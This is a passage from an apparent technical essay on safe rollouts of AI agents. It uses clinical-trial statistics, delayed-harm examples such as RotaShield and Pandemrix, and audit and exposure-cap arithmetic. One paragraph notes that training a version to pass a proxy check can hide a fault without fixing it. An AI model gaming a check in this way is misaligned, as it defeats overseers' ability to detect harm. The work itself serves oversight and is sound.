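The pilot's share of traffic affects the result more than the price of a harm does. When the share rises from 1% to 10%, the best pilot increases to about 127,000 tasks, but it ends after 1.3 million tasks across the service instead of 7.9 million, and the expected regret falls from $467,000 to about $64,000. The model includes no delay in noticing harms or rolling back, so a small share only makes users wait longer for a good version.

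The formula makes two simplifications. It counts all *m* pilot tasks as exposed to a bad version, although a developer who acts on the first report would stop after about 20,000 on average. This changes the total by only a few hundred dollars. The formula also treats the full release as final, which is a more serious simplification. If the developer kept monitoring and could still roll back instantly, a bad version released to everyone at once would cause two harms on average before its first report, the same as in a long pilot, and the pilot would only delay the benefit. A pilot is therefore worthwhile only if faults become harder to detect or reverse after the full release. This is often the case when harms take weeks to surface, which researchers study as delayed-feedback bandits.

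The example also leaves out false alarms. Suppose users of a good version send one mistaken report per million tasks. In a pilot of 79,000 tasks, a developer who stops at the first report would then withdraw a good version about 8% of the time. If the withdrawal is permanent, false alarms add about $3.6 million to the expected regret, far more than the other two losses together. If the developer investigates and resumes the rollout within a day, they add about $10,000 plus the cost of the staff's time, so stopping at the first report is reasonable when the developer can check it quickly.

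### When nobody knows how large the difference is

In the example, the new version causes either one harm per 10,000 tasks or none, but real versions can have any harm rate. With a benefit of 5 cents per task and a cost of $1,500 per harm, the new version is as good as the old one at a rate of one harm per 30,000 tasks. A version close to that rate produces one or two reports in a pilot of 79,000 tasks, which is too few to show whether it is slightly better or worse than the old version.

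Medical statisticians faced this difficulty first. In Anscombe's (1963) model, *N* patients need one of two treatments. Some take part in a trial, half on each treatment, and the rest then receive the treatment that seems better. *A Model for Selecting One of Two Medical Treatments* (Colton, 1963) counts only the loss from giving a patient the inferior treatment, and compares trial sizes under minimax, maximin and Bayesian criteria. *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (Jobjörnsson and Christensen, 2017) adds a variant in which patients outside the trial stay on the standard treatment while it runs, just as users outside a pilot release stay on the existing version.

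In these models the best trial size usually grows as a power of the population size, *N*. Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, prove that it grows in proportion to √*N* for a broad class of outcomes and smooth priors. A rough calculation shows why. A trial of *m* patients cannot reliably detect differences much smaller than 1/√*m*, in suitable units. Under a smooth prior, the probability that the true difference is that small is proportional to 1/√*m*. If the doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the loss per patient is also proportional to 1/√*m*. Multiplying the probability by the loss per patient and by *N* gives an expected loss proportional to *N*/*m*. The trial itself adds a loss proportional to *m*, and the total is smallest when *m* is proportional to √*N*.

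The chance of an error falls exponentially as the pilot gets longer if the fault is known. If it is unknown, the errors that remain in a longer test are about smaller and smaller differences, which are worth detecting only if enough people are affected. In Stallard and colleagues' formula, the trial size depends on how much probability the prior puts on the two treatments being equally good. The prior in the pilot example puts no probability on or near equality, so the best pilot grows only with the logarithm of *N*.

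Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, apply the same reasoning to marketing. A company shows each of two web pages to *n* visitors and then gives everyone else the page that did better. If *s* is the standard deviation of visitors' responses and σ is the standard deviation of average responses from page to page, the best *n* is at most

√*N* × *s*/(2σ)

They estimated the prior from 2,101 earlier website tests. For an audience of 100,000, the best test has 2,284 visitors per page, compared with 18,468 for a conventional significance test. The smaller test picks the worse page 10% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the larger one, but it produces 476 more clicks because most of its errors are between nearly equal pages and it leaves more visitors to benefit from the better page. If the audience were a hundred times as large, the best test would be about 11 times as large. In the pilot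 example, the same increase in audience would only about double the best size.

These savings depend on wrong choices doing little harm, as in marketing. Feit and Berman assume that if two pages are equally good, it makes no difference which one a company chooses. In an AI release, a rare severe harm can outweigh a small benefit on every other task, and a test large enough to compare average benefits may be too small to include even one such harm.

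If the developer has no prior and plans for the worst difference, the test has to grow faster. The rough calculation then has no factor for the probability of a small difference, so the loss after the test is proportional to *N*/√*m* and the best *m* to *N*^(2/3). *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, gives the same power for a test of fixed size when the difference is unknown. When Kawato and Sakaguchi limited the difference to 1 and increased the population from 1,000 to 5,000, the best test grew from 180 people to 534, almost exactly in proportion to *N*^(2/3).

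Kawato and Sakaguchi also show how much it helps to know the size of the difference between treatments relative to random variation. If the difference is half the combined standard deviation of the two groups, increasing the population from 500 to 20,000 raises the best test size only from 38 people to 91. If it is one fiftieth of that standard deviation, the best test size rises from 165 to 5,184. They prove that a balanced test should never include more than a third of the population, whatever the difference. A larger test identifies the better treatment more often but leaves too few people to benefit from it. In simulations based on a US job-training experiment with 20,000 people, testing two thirds of them instead of one third reduced wrong choices from 18.7% to 10.6% but raised regret by more than a quarter.

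Regret is usually greatest when the options differ by a moderate amount. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) describes a trial with 145 patients per treatment in which doctors adopt whichever treatment did better. Regret is highest when the treatments differ by about 3 percentage points, in which case doctors adopt the worse one about 35% of the time. A much smaller difference causes little regret even if they choose wrongly, and they seldom choose wrongly when the difference is much larger. The previous section showed a similar pattern for faults that raise the harm rate.

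A developer does not have to fix the size of the test in advance. Testing first and then settling on one version is called explore-then-commit, a term from bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. Garivier and colleagues show that if the difference Δ between the versions is known, a test of the best fixed size has a regret of about 4 ln *T*/Δ over *T* steps. A sequential probability ratio test reduces this to a quarter, because it stops as soon as the evidence is clear. If Δ is unknown, no fixed size works well for all values. A rule that uses the data to stop early when the difference is large and continue when it is small brings regret back to about 4 ln *T*/Δ. In *Sequential medical trials*, Lai, Levin and colleagues (1980) had already found that three such stopping rules did much better than any fixed trial size.

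Never committing to one version reduces regret further. Garivier and colleagues prove that, over a long period, the best strategies that remain free to switch have half the regret of the best explore-then-commit strategies. Thompson sampling, a common strategy that remains free to switch, sends each user to a version with the probability that this version is the better one, given the results so far. In Feit and Berman's website example, it produced 136 more clicks than their test, out of nearly 70,000. They consider their simpler test good enough there, but across their simulations its worst losses were larger, because a company that commits to the wrong page cannot correct the mistake. An AI developer can keep the ability to switch by monitoring after full release and keeping the old version ready to run.

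### Objections to averaging losses

Stallard and colleagues say that medical researchers have very rarely used these methods in practice. One reason for caution is that the people harmed are often not the people who benefit. Suppose each harm in the pilot example costs $400. A faulty version would then do 4 cents of harm and 5 cents of good per task, so it would count as an improvement under the formula. Over a billion tasks, it would cause 100,000 harms, worth $40 million, while other users would gain $50 million in amounts of 5 cents.

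A defender of the method can answer that delay also harms people, and that the developer could compensate those who are harmed. But at a visibility of one half, the developer never learns of half the harms, so it cannot compensate for them. Another remedy is to give harm more weight than benefit. According to Jobjörnsson and Christensen, critics often said that Anscombe's model neglected ethics, and later researchers responded by adding ethical costs or by requiring the trial to end before it had used a fixed fraction of the patients. *Beyond P-Values* accepts as valid the concern that minimising regret encourages unethical experiments, and suggests more cautious learning methods as a possible answer. Choosing pilot users at random spreads the risk fairly among users, but it does not address the risk to people who never agreed to use the agent, such as someone who receives an email the agent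 sent by mistake.

People also disagree about how to value some harms, such as a leaked medical record or a suicide after a conversation with a chatbot. The usual reply is that every rollout schedule implies a price for harm, even if nobody states it. In the pilot example, a developer who stops after 20,000 tasks acts as if each harm cost about $550. Stating the price at least lets others dispute it. Manski describes a melanoma trial reanalysis that did this for a common side effect of surgery, using an earlier study's estimate that it reduced a patient's welfare by one fifth. With that weight and the level of regret implied by the trial's own planning, 488 patients would have been enough, compared with the 1,939 who took part.

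In the pilot example, the price assigned to each harm has little effect on the length of the pilot, because it appears inside a logarithm. But the price also determines whether the version counts as bad. Below $500 per harm, under the formula, it is better to release the faulty version to everyone without a pilot. Whether a harm is priced at $400 or $600 therefore matters more than whether it is priced at $1,500 or $15,000.

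An average can also hide a small chance of catastrophe. The best pilot in the example has an expected regret of $467,000, but in about one release in 1,000, a bad version passes the pilot and causes a net loss of $99 million. The formula also gives the same pilot whether every harm costs $1,500 or one in 1,000 costs $1.5 million and the rest cost nothing. A developer can include catastrophes in the average at their full cost, or weight large losses more than in proportion to their size. Both methods require estimating the probability of an event that may never have happened, and an estimate that is too low by a factor of 100 makes the catastrophe's contribution to the average too low by the same factor. Hard limits on exposure do not depend on such an estimate, and a harm budget restricts the cumulative loss directly.

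The weakest point of the calculation may be that the developer, who profits from an early release, also chooses the prior. If the developer puts the chance of a bad version at 1% instead of 5%, the best pilot shrinks from 79,000 tasks to about 46,000, and a bad version passes 10% of the time instead of 1.9%. If the developer believes that fewer than one version in 1,000 is bad, it is best to skip the pilot. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* gives a similar example from medicine, in which the best trial for a disease with fewer than 3,000 patients has no participants and the regulator approves the new treatment on prior belief alone.

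One remedy is to estimate the prior from past releases, as Feit and Berman did with past website tests. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing*, also suggest using historical data, and they show that a known prior allows stronger guarantees than planning for the worst case. This works well for web pages because companies test thousands of them, but an AI developer has far fewer major releases to learn from, and the next one may have abilities the earlier ones lacked. Past records also omit faults that nobody reported, so a prior based on them tends to be too optimistic.

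Minimax regret does not require a prior, but someone must still list the possible faults, and a developer can shorten the pilot by leaving out the rarer ones. An outside body could set the prior or the list. The developer can also publish the best pilot size for several priors, to show readers how much the decision depends on the developer's optimism. In the example, raising the probability of a bad version from 5% to 20% lengthens the best pilot by about 31,000 tasks, or a little over a day of the version's year in use.

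## Harms that surface weeks after the action

The alarm and the pilot in the earlier sections both relied on people noticing each harm at once. With agents, that is often impossible. An agent that enters the wrong bank details for a supplier appears to have finished its task until the next payment goes to the wrong account. If an agent loosens a folder's permissions to make a file load, the harm comes when an outsider finds the folder. A bad renewal clause in a contract does no harm until the renewal date, and code that mishandles leap years runs correctly until 29 February.

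Some of these delays vary from case to case, while others end on a fixed date. Suppose a release on 1 October handles 10,000 tasks a day and, at the running example's rate of one harm per 10,000 tasks, introduces faults into code that will fail on 1 January. The monitor receives no reports for 92 days, and then about 92 harms appear together. An alarm set to go off at the third report gives no protection, because the third report arrives with all the others.

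### Late surfacing and late reporting

The surfacing delay ends when someone could notice the effect. If a user notices it and waits a week before writing to support, that week is reporting delay. Each day of either delay keeps the faulty version in use a day longer. A developer can shorten the reporting delay with a better form or a larger support team, but these don't shorten the surfacing delay, because users have nothing to report until the effect is noticeable.

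RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine later withdrawn in the US, caused harm that appeared quickly but was reported slowly. Regulators licensed it on 31 August 1998. In rare cases it caused intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one segment folds into another, and the risk was greatest three to seven days after the first dose. *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, by the US public health agency CDC, says that the national reporting system received reports of ten cases between 18 December 1998 and 2 June 1999, compared with four for other vaccines in the preceding eight years. The count reached 15 by 6 July, and on 16 July the agency recommended that doctors suspend use of the vaccine. By then infants had received an estimated 1.5 million doses (CDC 1999).

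At the end of December the system held 112 reports of cases that had begun before 15 August. Most of these infants had probably fallen ill before the suspension, but their doctors reported it only afterwards. News of the suspension presumably prompted some of the late reports, and some infants would have had an obstruction even without the vaccine. CDC estimates roughly one case per 10,000 doses and about 50% under-reporting, which match the harm rate and visibility in the running example. At that frequency, 1.5 million doses would cause about 150 cases, ten times the number of reports the agency acted on.

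Pandemrix, an influenza vaccine used in Europe during the 2009 pandemic, did harm that took much longer to surface. Some children who received it developed narcolepsy, a disorder that causes excessive daytime sleepiness. In most Finnish cases, symptoms started about two months after vaccination, according to CIDRAP's *Finland finds link between pandemic vaccine and narcolepsy cases*. Reports of a possible link emerged only in August 2010. On 18 August the Swedish regulator announced that it had received six, as Patrick recounts in *Sleep Review*. A preliminary Swedish report in September found no link, but in March 2011 the regulator published data from four counties that showed a fourfold increase in risk among vaccinated children.

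The final Finnish estimate was 6 extra narcolepsy cases per 100,000 people vaccinated, according to CIDRAP's *Probe on narcolepsy-H1N1 vaccine link finds genetic risk factor*. About 75% of the Finnish children in the national study had received the vaccine, so a withdrawal in August 2010 came too late for most of them. The EU's disease control agency, ECDC, notes that the Finnish researchers ended their main analysis period in mid-August because media attention began then. Publicity sends more people to the doctor, which makes later counts hard to compare with earlier ones. A developer that announces a suspected fault should expect the same distortion in the reports it receives.

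### The cost of a delay when traffic is steady

Unresolved exposure is the number of exposures that have already happened but whose outcome nobody can yet know. With steady traffic,

unresolved exposure = exposures per day × surfacing delay in days

With 10,000 tasks a day and harms that take 21 days to surface, 210,000 tasks are unresolved at any time. At a rate of one harm per 10,000 tasks, those tasks include 21 harms on average.

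In the running example, an average of six harms occur by the time of the third one that will produce a report. At this traffic that takes six days. But the third report itself cannot arrive before day 27 on average, and by then 27 harms have occurred. In general,

harms before the alarm = *k*/*q* + *p* × unresolved exposure

where *p* is the excess harm rate. Unlike the first term, the second grows with the traffic and the harm rate. A fault ten times as common causes 216 harms before the alarm, while one ten times rarer causes 8. A long delay can therefore reverse the earlier pattern, in which milder faults often did more damage.

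A small release keeps the second term low. Under Uber's five-day schedule, with 200,000 tasks a day across the whole service, every check happens before the first harm can surface, and more than 400 harms occur before the third report. If the developer holds the new version at 1% of traffic, about 10 occur, but the alarm takes 51 days on average instead of about 24.

These figures assume that every harm takes exactly 21 days to surface. If the delay varies, some harms surface sooner, so detection comes earlier. If delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of 21 days, the third report arrives after about 18 days on average, when about 18 harms have occurred instead of 27.

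The developer will also keep receiving reports after the rollback. In the example with a fixed delay, the 21 unresolved harms surface over the next three weeks. Staff who sort reports by arrival date could think the rollback failed, so they need to sort them by task date.

### When use grows during the delay

New products often grow quickly, and then the tasks of the last few weeks outnumber all the earlier ones. If traffic doubles every *d* days and the delay lasts *D* days, daily traffic grows during the delay by the factor

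*M* = 2^(*D*/*d*)

The total number of harms grows by at least the same factor between the third reportable harm and the report of it.

Suppose use starts at 1,000 tasks a day and triples every week, which means that it doubles about every 4.4 days. The service reaches its 60,000th task, and on average its sixth harm, after about 15 days. Daily traffic is then about 10,400 tasks, close to the steady example. But three more triplings follow before the third report, so *M* is 27. The exact average is

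harms before the alarm = *M* × *k*/*q* + (*M* − 1) × *h*/*g*

where *h* is the expected number of harms per day at launch, here 0.1, and *g* is ln 2/*d*, the daily growth rate, here 0.157. The first term gives 162 harms and the second about 17, for a total of about 179. The second term appears because the service starts with 1,000 tasks a day but with no past tasks, so the total at first grows faster than the traffic.

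The table gives *M* for several delays and growth rates.

| Delay | Use doubles every 30 days | Use doubles weekly | Use triples weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 7 days | 1.2 | 2 | 3 |
| 21 days | 1.6 | 8 | 27 |
| 60 days | 4 | 380 | 12,300 |

The largest values are unrealistic because few products can triple every week for two months. For a mature service whose traffic takes a year or more to double, the multiplier hardly matters, so the steady formula is good enough.

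Reporting and decision delays also count towards *D*. If users in the fast-growing example take another week to send their reports, the 179 harms become about 537. Each day the developer cuts from the total delay reduces the harm by about 15%.

Growth also makes a clean record less informative. With *M* at 27, about 96% of the tasks the agent has done are less than 21 days old. The developer could truthfully report that nobody had found any harm in over a million tasks, even though only about 4% of them were old enough to judge.

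### Giving partial credit for partial follow-up

A monitor that ignores the delay may also clear a faulty version. Suppose the old version causes one harm per 10,000 tasks, users report every harm, and each takes 21 days to surface. At 10,000 tasks a day, the old rate would produce an average of three reports in the first three days if harms surfaced immediately. No reports can arrive that early, but Wald's sequential test counts their absence as evidence of safety. When testing for a doubled harm rate with the limits used earlier, the developer would accept any version, however dangerous, on day three, 18 days before the first harm could surface.

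Cancer researchers faced a related problem in phase I trials, which look for the highest dose with tolerable side effects. In the continual reassessment method, they fit a curve relating dose to the risk of a serious side effect, update it after each patient, and give the next patient the dose whose estimated risk is closest to a target. If side effects can take months to appear, researchers would have to wait months between patients. Cheung and Chappell's *Sequential designs for phase I clinical trials with late-onset toxicities* (2000) proposed a version that lets new patients enter before doctors have finished following earlier ones.

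The method weights each patient without a side effect by the fraction of the follow-up period completed. If π is the estimated risk at the patient's dose, a patient who has had the side effect adds ln π to the log-likelihood, and a patient without it after *t* weeks of a *T*-week period adds (*t*/*T*) × ln(1 − π). A patient without the side effect after four weeks of a 12-week period therefore counts a third as much as one who has completed the period without it. If 30 patients arrive two weeks apart and doctors treat each on arrival, the trial takes about 16 months. It would take about seven years if doctors waited 12 weeks after each patient before treating the next.

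A developer can weight tasks in the same way before calculating how many reports to expect. After a week at 10,000 tasks a day, the 70,000 tasks count as about 11,700 if the follow-up period is 21 days. This figure is correct if harms surface evenly over the 21 days, but it should be zero if they all take the full 21 days.

Ameyor, Kubuafor and Baidoo (2026) argue in *Adaptive Weighting for Time-to-Event Continual Reassessment Method* that the original weights can lead doctors to raise doses too quickly when side effects come late. Their new weights depend on when side effects have occurred so far. In their simulations of 30-patient trials, the share of patients who received too high a dose fell from 34.0% to 20.2%. This is weak evidence for the new weights, because the published formula gives a weight of zero to a patient who completes follow-up without a side effect. That discards the best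 evidence that a dose is safe, so the design will tend to be cautious whether or not it estimates the timing of side effects well.

### Stopping exposure before deciding

Larger clinical trials often use group sequential tests, in which researchers analyze the results at several planned points and can stop early. If outcomes take time to appear, each analysis leaves out people who have been treated but whose outcomes have not yet appeared. *Group sequential tests for delayed responses* (Hampson and Jennison, 2013) calls these people pipeline subjects. They are the medical equivalent of unresolved exposure. In a stroke trial the paper describes, the monitoring board recommended ending recruitment after 140 responses, when a further 89 patients had incomplete records.

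Outcomes that are still pending at an interim analysis can change a trial's result. A test statistic of 2.4 might cross a stopping limit of 2.3 and then fall to 2.1 when the remaining outcomes arrive, which leaves the researchers unsure whether they may claim success. Hampson and Jennison's design separates the decision to stop recruiting from the decision to claim success. If the interim result crosses a limit, the researchers stop recruiting, wait until every patient already recruited has an outcome, and compare the full data with a second limit. They choose all the limits in advance so that the whole procedure keeps the intended error rates.

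The paper's main result is that early stopping spares fewer patients when outcomes are delayed. With three analyses and an immediate outcome, its best design needs about 30% fewer patients on average than a trial of fixed size. That reduction shrinks by about half as the delay rises from zero to a quarter of the recruitment period, because many of the patients whom early stopping would have spared have already had the treatment by the first analysis. Delay has much less effect on the time saved. In an example based on the stroke trial, with a 120-day delay, the fastest design took 360 days on average, compared with 484 for the fixed trial.

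A developer can use the same two steps by returning users to the old version when reports look suspicious, then deciding whether to withdraw the new one permanently after the unresolved tasks have had time to show harm. The developer can resume the rollout if the new version turns out to be sound, whereas researchers using this design may not restart recruitment. Hampson and Jennison found that pipeline data seldom overturned the first decision. In a trial of a cholesterol drug with 16 patients in the pipeline, the chance of a reversal was at most 1%. Reversals are more likely when the interim result is borderline. In a two-stage design with a delay of 0.3 of the recruitment period, later data reversed the result more than half the time if the treatment had no effect and the interim result only just reached the upper limit. When the evidence is borderline, it therefore makes sense to wait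 for the remaining outcomes before withdrawing a version permanently, provided that the version is out of use in the meantime.

Trial designers can also reduce the pipeline before the trial starts. Hampson and Jennison cite a trial in which halving the recruitment rate and measuring the outcome after 12 weeks instead of 26 cut the number of pipeline subjects from 208 to 48. The formula for unresolved exposure also gives 48 (half of 208, times 12/26). A developer can likewise expose users more slowly or measure outcomes sooner, and a fixed cap on unresolved exposure automatically slows the rate of exposure.

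### Learning while outcomes are outstanding

Clinical researchers can stop and wait, but a website that chooses advertisements has to show each visitor one before it knows whether the previous visitor clicked. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) studies how such delays affect regret.

If each option's results come from a fixed distribution, they show that any bandit algorithm designed for immediate feedback can be adapted with queues. Results go into a separate queue for each option. When the algorithm asks to try an option, it receives a result from that option's queue. If the queue is empty, the system keeps choosing the same option for real users until a result arrives. The algorithm thus runs as if there were no delay, and the expected regret is at most

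regret without delay + sum over options of (loss per use × expected maximum number of unresolved uses)

For a release with one faulty version, the added part is the excess harm rate times the greatest unresolved exposure, which is also the second term in the steady-traffic formula. In the steady example, it is 21 harms. Joulani and colleagues also show that a few very long delays have little effect if the average delay is finite. With one task per step, an average delay of 210,000 steps and a billion tasks in total, the expected maximum number of unresolved tasks is at most about 214,000.

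The penalty can be much larger when results may change arbitrarily over time (the adversarial setting). For this setting, Joulani and colleagues run many copies of the algorithm, each of which makes one decision and waits for the result before making another. With 210,000 results outstanding, they need 210,001 copies, and each learns from only a tiny share of the data. If regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of tasks, the bound becomes about 458 times as large. They had not proved that this penalty is unavoidable for bandit algorithms.

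Both results assume that the delay does not depend on the outcome, but with agents it often does. A user may confirm a good outcome the same afternoon, while a bad one takes three weeks to surface. The first reports are then all favourable, and an algorithm that relies on them will send more users to the faulty version. The queue method also keeps using an option while reports on it are pending. That is acceptable for advertisements, where a wrong choice loses a click, but not for an agent whose mistakes could do serious harm.

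### Waiting for a cohort

A developer can release the version to a fixed number of tasks, stop, and wait for their outcomes. In the running example, a cohort of 60,000 tasks contains six harms on average, no matter how long they take to surface or how fast demand is growing. The chance that the cohort produces at least one report is 95%.

Waiting costs the benefit a good version would have provided in the meantime. The service in the pilot example handles about 2.7 million tasks a day, and a good version is worth 5 cents per task. If 95% of versions are good, a 21-day wait forgoes about $2.7 million on average. If the developer instead releases the version to everyone, and can still roll back when harms surface, a bad version does a net $5.75 million of damage in 21 days at $1,500 per harm. Since only 5% of versions are bad, the expected damage is about $290,000, so on average it is cheaper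 not to wait.

Waiting is cheaper than releasing immediately when a harm costs more than $10,000. The length of the delay doesn't affect this threshold, because a longer delay raises the costs of both choices in proportion. Nobody learns anything about the version from its harms during the delay, so the calculation depends entirely on the developer's prior belief that the version is good. If that belief is wrong, immediate release causes about 5,750 harms before the first one can surface.

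A developer that updates an agent every week will also have released three newer versions before the cohort's results arrive. The results still apply to whatever those versions share with the old one, but someone has to judge how much they share.

### Early proxy signals

A proxy is something the developer can measure early and that tends to accompany the later harm. For an agent, it might be a failed automated test, a user undoing the agent's work, or a change to access rights that the task didn't require. Similarly, doctors testing a treatment to prevent bone fractures within five years could measure bone density after one year.

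Hampson and Jennison use such early measurements to improve the interim estimate of a treatment's long-term effect. Researchers learn how closely early and long-term results are related from the patients who have both, then use that relationship to draw information from patients who have only the early result. With a correlation of about 0.7, a patient who has only the early result adds between a third and a half as much information as one with both. With a correlation of about 0.9, the patient adds between two thirds and four fifths as much. The final decision still uses only the long-term outcome.

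In the fracture example, with a planned duration of ten years, the best sequential design without bone density needed 93.5% as many patients as a fixed trial. Using bone density reduced this to 90.4% at a correlation of 0.7 and to 85.9% at 0.9. The gain is modest because even the early measurement takes a year. A fast proxy could help an AI developer far more. If it flagged half of the harmful tasks within a day and no harmless ones, the alarm would go off after about seven harms in both the steady and fast-growing examples, instead of 27 and 179 respectively.

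A proxy can mislead when the new version changes how the proxy relates to the harm, just as user reports mislead when a version's mistakes become more convincing. This is especially likely if the developer trained the new version to pass the check, since training can remove the warning sign without fixing the fault. A proxy can also make a new version look worse than it is, for example when the version asks users for more corrections but prevents errors that would have surfaced later.

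The developer can test the relation between the proxy and later harm by following a random sample of the new version's tasks to their final outcome. This takes as long as the harms take to surface, so for the first three weeks the developer has to assume that the proxy works as it did for the old version. Because that assumption may be wrong, a reassuring proxy reading is only a weak reason to speed up a rollout, though an alarming one is still a good reason to pause it.

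### Audits and checks that bring effects forward

An audit looks for harm in past actions without waiting for complaints. After the first RotaShield reports, researchers used the records of 463,277 children in managed care organisations, of whom 56,253 had received the vaccine. CDC says vaccinated infants were 30 times as likely as others to have an obstruction three to seven days after the first dose. Because the records covered every child, the result did not depend on whether a doctor had reported a case.

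An auditor can check the bank details or access rights an agent has changed without waiting for a payment to fail. The expense is mostly labour. At one harm per 10,000 tasks, auditors must review about 30,000 random tasks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At five minutes each, that takes 2,500 hours. If all the harms come from the 1% of tasks that change payment details, and the auditors know this, they need to review only 300 of those tasks, which takes 25 hours. They lose this advantage if they guess the wrong category. They also need logs detailed enough to show what the agent changed, and permission to read customers' work.

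An audit after a rollback can still prevent losses, because a harmful action that has not surfaced may not yet have caused one. In the steady example, 21 of the 27 harmful actions have not surfaced when the alarm goes off. If those 21 involve payment details, auditors could check the 2,100 relevant tasks among the 210,000 unresolved ones in about 175 hours and correct the errors before the next payments go out.

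Developers can also make an effect surface early. Engineers can run the agent's code with the clock set to the end of the year, or start a month-end reconciliation on the day the agent changes the accounts. A test account with no access rights can try to open the agent's folders every hour, so a weakened permission is found within the hour. These checks shorten the surfacing delay itself, but each covers only a failure that someone has thought of. Engineers should run them on copies where possible, since a reconciliation or a shifted clock can disrupt a live system. No such test exists for a bad contract term, so a lawyer has to read it.

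The developer can plant known errors to find out how well its checks work. If reviewers and automatic checks together find 60 of 100 planted errors, that suggests a visibility of about 60% for errors of that kind. The estimate is probably too high for real faults, because the people who design the planted errors can only include mistakes they already know how to recognise. Planting errors also creates a risk, because someone may rely on those the checks miss unless the developer removes them first.

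## Exposure caps and the worst case they bound

Audits, proxy signals and sequential tests all depend on someone recognising a harm. An exposure cap works even if nobody does. If a developer permits a fixed number of tasks, and no task can cause more than a certain loss, then

worst-case loss = permitted exposures × largest loss per exposure

The formula does not include a harm rate, visibility or prior, so a developer cannot loosen it by being optimistic about the new version. Its result is the same whether the version is sound or fails on every task.

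The drawback is that this worst case is usually far above the likely loss. In the running example, 60,000 tasks cause six harms on average, or $9,000 at $1,500 per harm, but the worst case is $90 million. A developer with a harm budget (a preset limit on total loss) of $100,000 would have to stop after 66 tasks. If the agent could lose at most $50 on each task, the same budget would allow 2,000. A developer who accepts a small chance of exceeding the budget can permit more tasks, but once again needs an estimate of the harm rate.

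### What to cap

| Cap on | Example | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 accounts | How many people use the version | Tasks per user, harm to outsiders |
| Total tasks | 60,000 tasks, then a decision | Number of chances to do harm | Loss per task |
| Unresolved tasks | 21,000 tasks less than 21 days old | Harm that nobody could have noticed yet | Total harm over a long rollout |
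| Actions within a task | $50 of spending, no deletions | Loss per task | Number of tasks, losses of other kinds |

A cap on users is the easiest to apply and the loosest, because it doesn't limit how many tasks each user runs. If 1,000 people each run one task a day, they run 21,000 tasks in three weeks. If each sets the agent to run every ten minutes, they run about three million in the same period.

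A cap on unresolved tasks frees up capacity as old tasks pass the age at which their harms would have surfaced. The rollout can therefore continue indefinitely, and if harms surface but are never reported to the developer, they can continue too. A cap on total tasks limits those harms, but it stops good versions as well as bad ones, and someone then has to decide whether to continue the rollout.

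Limits on what one task may do reduce the other factor in the formula. A developer can restrict the agent's spending, give it read-only access, or require a person to approve irreversible actions. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' tool calls are irreversible. If that holds for a new agent, requiring approval would interrupt about one call in 125.

### The speed limit from unresolved tasks

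If harms take *d* days to surface, each task counts against the cap for *d* days. With a cap of *M* unresolved tasks, at most *M* tasks can start in any period of *d* days, so

maximum average speed = *M*/*d*

A cap of 21,000 tasks and a detection delay of 21 days allow an average of 1,000 tasks a day. The developer can stay within the cap by running all 21,000 in one morning and then waiting three weeks. If the delay turns out to be 42 days, the permitted average falls to 500 a day.

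Capping the number of unresolved tasks prevents the rapid growth that made delayed harms so damaging earlier. Without a cap, an average of 179 harms occur before the third report in the service whose use triples every week. A cap of 21,000 unresolved tasks holds use at its starting level of 1,000 tasks a day, and the average falls to about eight harms, the usual six plus two among the tasks still unresolved. With the cap, the alarm takes an average of 81 days instead of 36, and if the version is good, most of the people who want it have to wait.

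The developer has to choose *d*, and some harms will take longer than *d* to surface. A harm that surfaces after its task has left the count affects monitoring in the same way as a harm that nobody reports. If a tenth of harms surface that late, a visibility of 50% is effectively 45% when the developer judges the resolved tasks.

### How much larger the next stage may be

A developer that never raises the cap never finishes the rollout. Resolved tasks provide the evidence for raising it. Suppose *m* tasks have resolved without a single report. With a harm rate of *p* and visibility *q*, the probability of that result is about e^(−*pqm*), which falls to 5% when *pqm* is 3. Any version with a harm rate above

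3/(*qm*)

would therefore have produced a report at least 95% of the time. This is the 95% upper bound on the harm rate. If the next stage is *r* times as large, it has *rm* tasks, and at that bound it causes an average of

*rm* × 3/(*qm*) = 3*r*/*q* harms

At a visibility of one half, that is 60 harms for tenfold growth and 12 for doubling, regardless of the stage's size. A step from 1,000 tasks to 10,000 carries the same number of harms at the bound as a step from 10 million to 100 million, because the larger stage has ruled out all but much rarer faults.

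A version as bad as the bound passes only one time in 20, so the average number of harms from growing tenfold is below 60. If the developer stops at any report, the expected number of harms in the next stage is *prm* × e^(−*pqm*). This is greatest when *p* is 1/(*qm*), and a version with that rate passes 37% of the time. The table gives both figures for *q* = 0.5 and the time needed to grow from 1,000 tasks to 100 million if each step waits 21 days for results.

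| Growth per step | Harms in the next stage at the 95% bound | Greatest expected harms in the next stage | Steps | Days of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 1.5 | 17 | 357 |
| 5 | 30 | 3.7 | 8 | 168 |
| 10 | 60 | 7.4 | 5 | 105 |

Tenfold growth takes about eight months less than doubling but results in five times as many harms when a bad version gets through. Resolved tasks from all earlier stages count towards *m* if the version has not changed. Under doubling, these tasks add up to nearly the size of the next stage, which reduces the 12 harms to about six.

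Uber's five-day schedule raises the share of users by factors of 5, 4, 2.5 and 2. If each day's tasks resolved overnight and traffic were steady, the rule would give limits of 30, 24, 15 and 12 harms. With a 21-day delay, *m* is zero at every step, so the rule gives no limit.

### Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit

The growth rule assumes that whoever sets the limit knows as much as the people running the release. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) drops that assumption. The paper models a regulator and an AI firm that chooses the scale of a technology in each period. The technology is either good for society, so more scale brings more benefit, or bad, so more scale does more harm. The firm can raise the scale or hold it steady but never reduce it.

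People learn about a technology by scaling it up and by waiting. Scaling risks locking in a bad technology, and waiting delays the benefits if the technology is good. Earlier models included only one of these ways of learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo include both and let them interact, so new information can change how people interpret what they saw at a smaller scale. Their model suits agent errors that take weeks to surface, because the developer has to run the tasks and then wait for the errors to appear.

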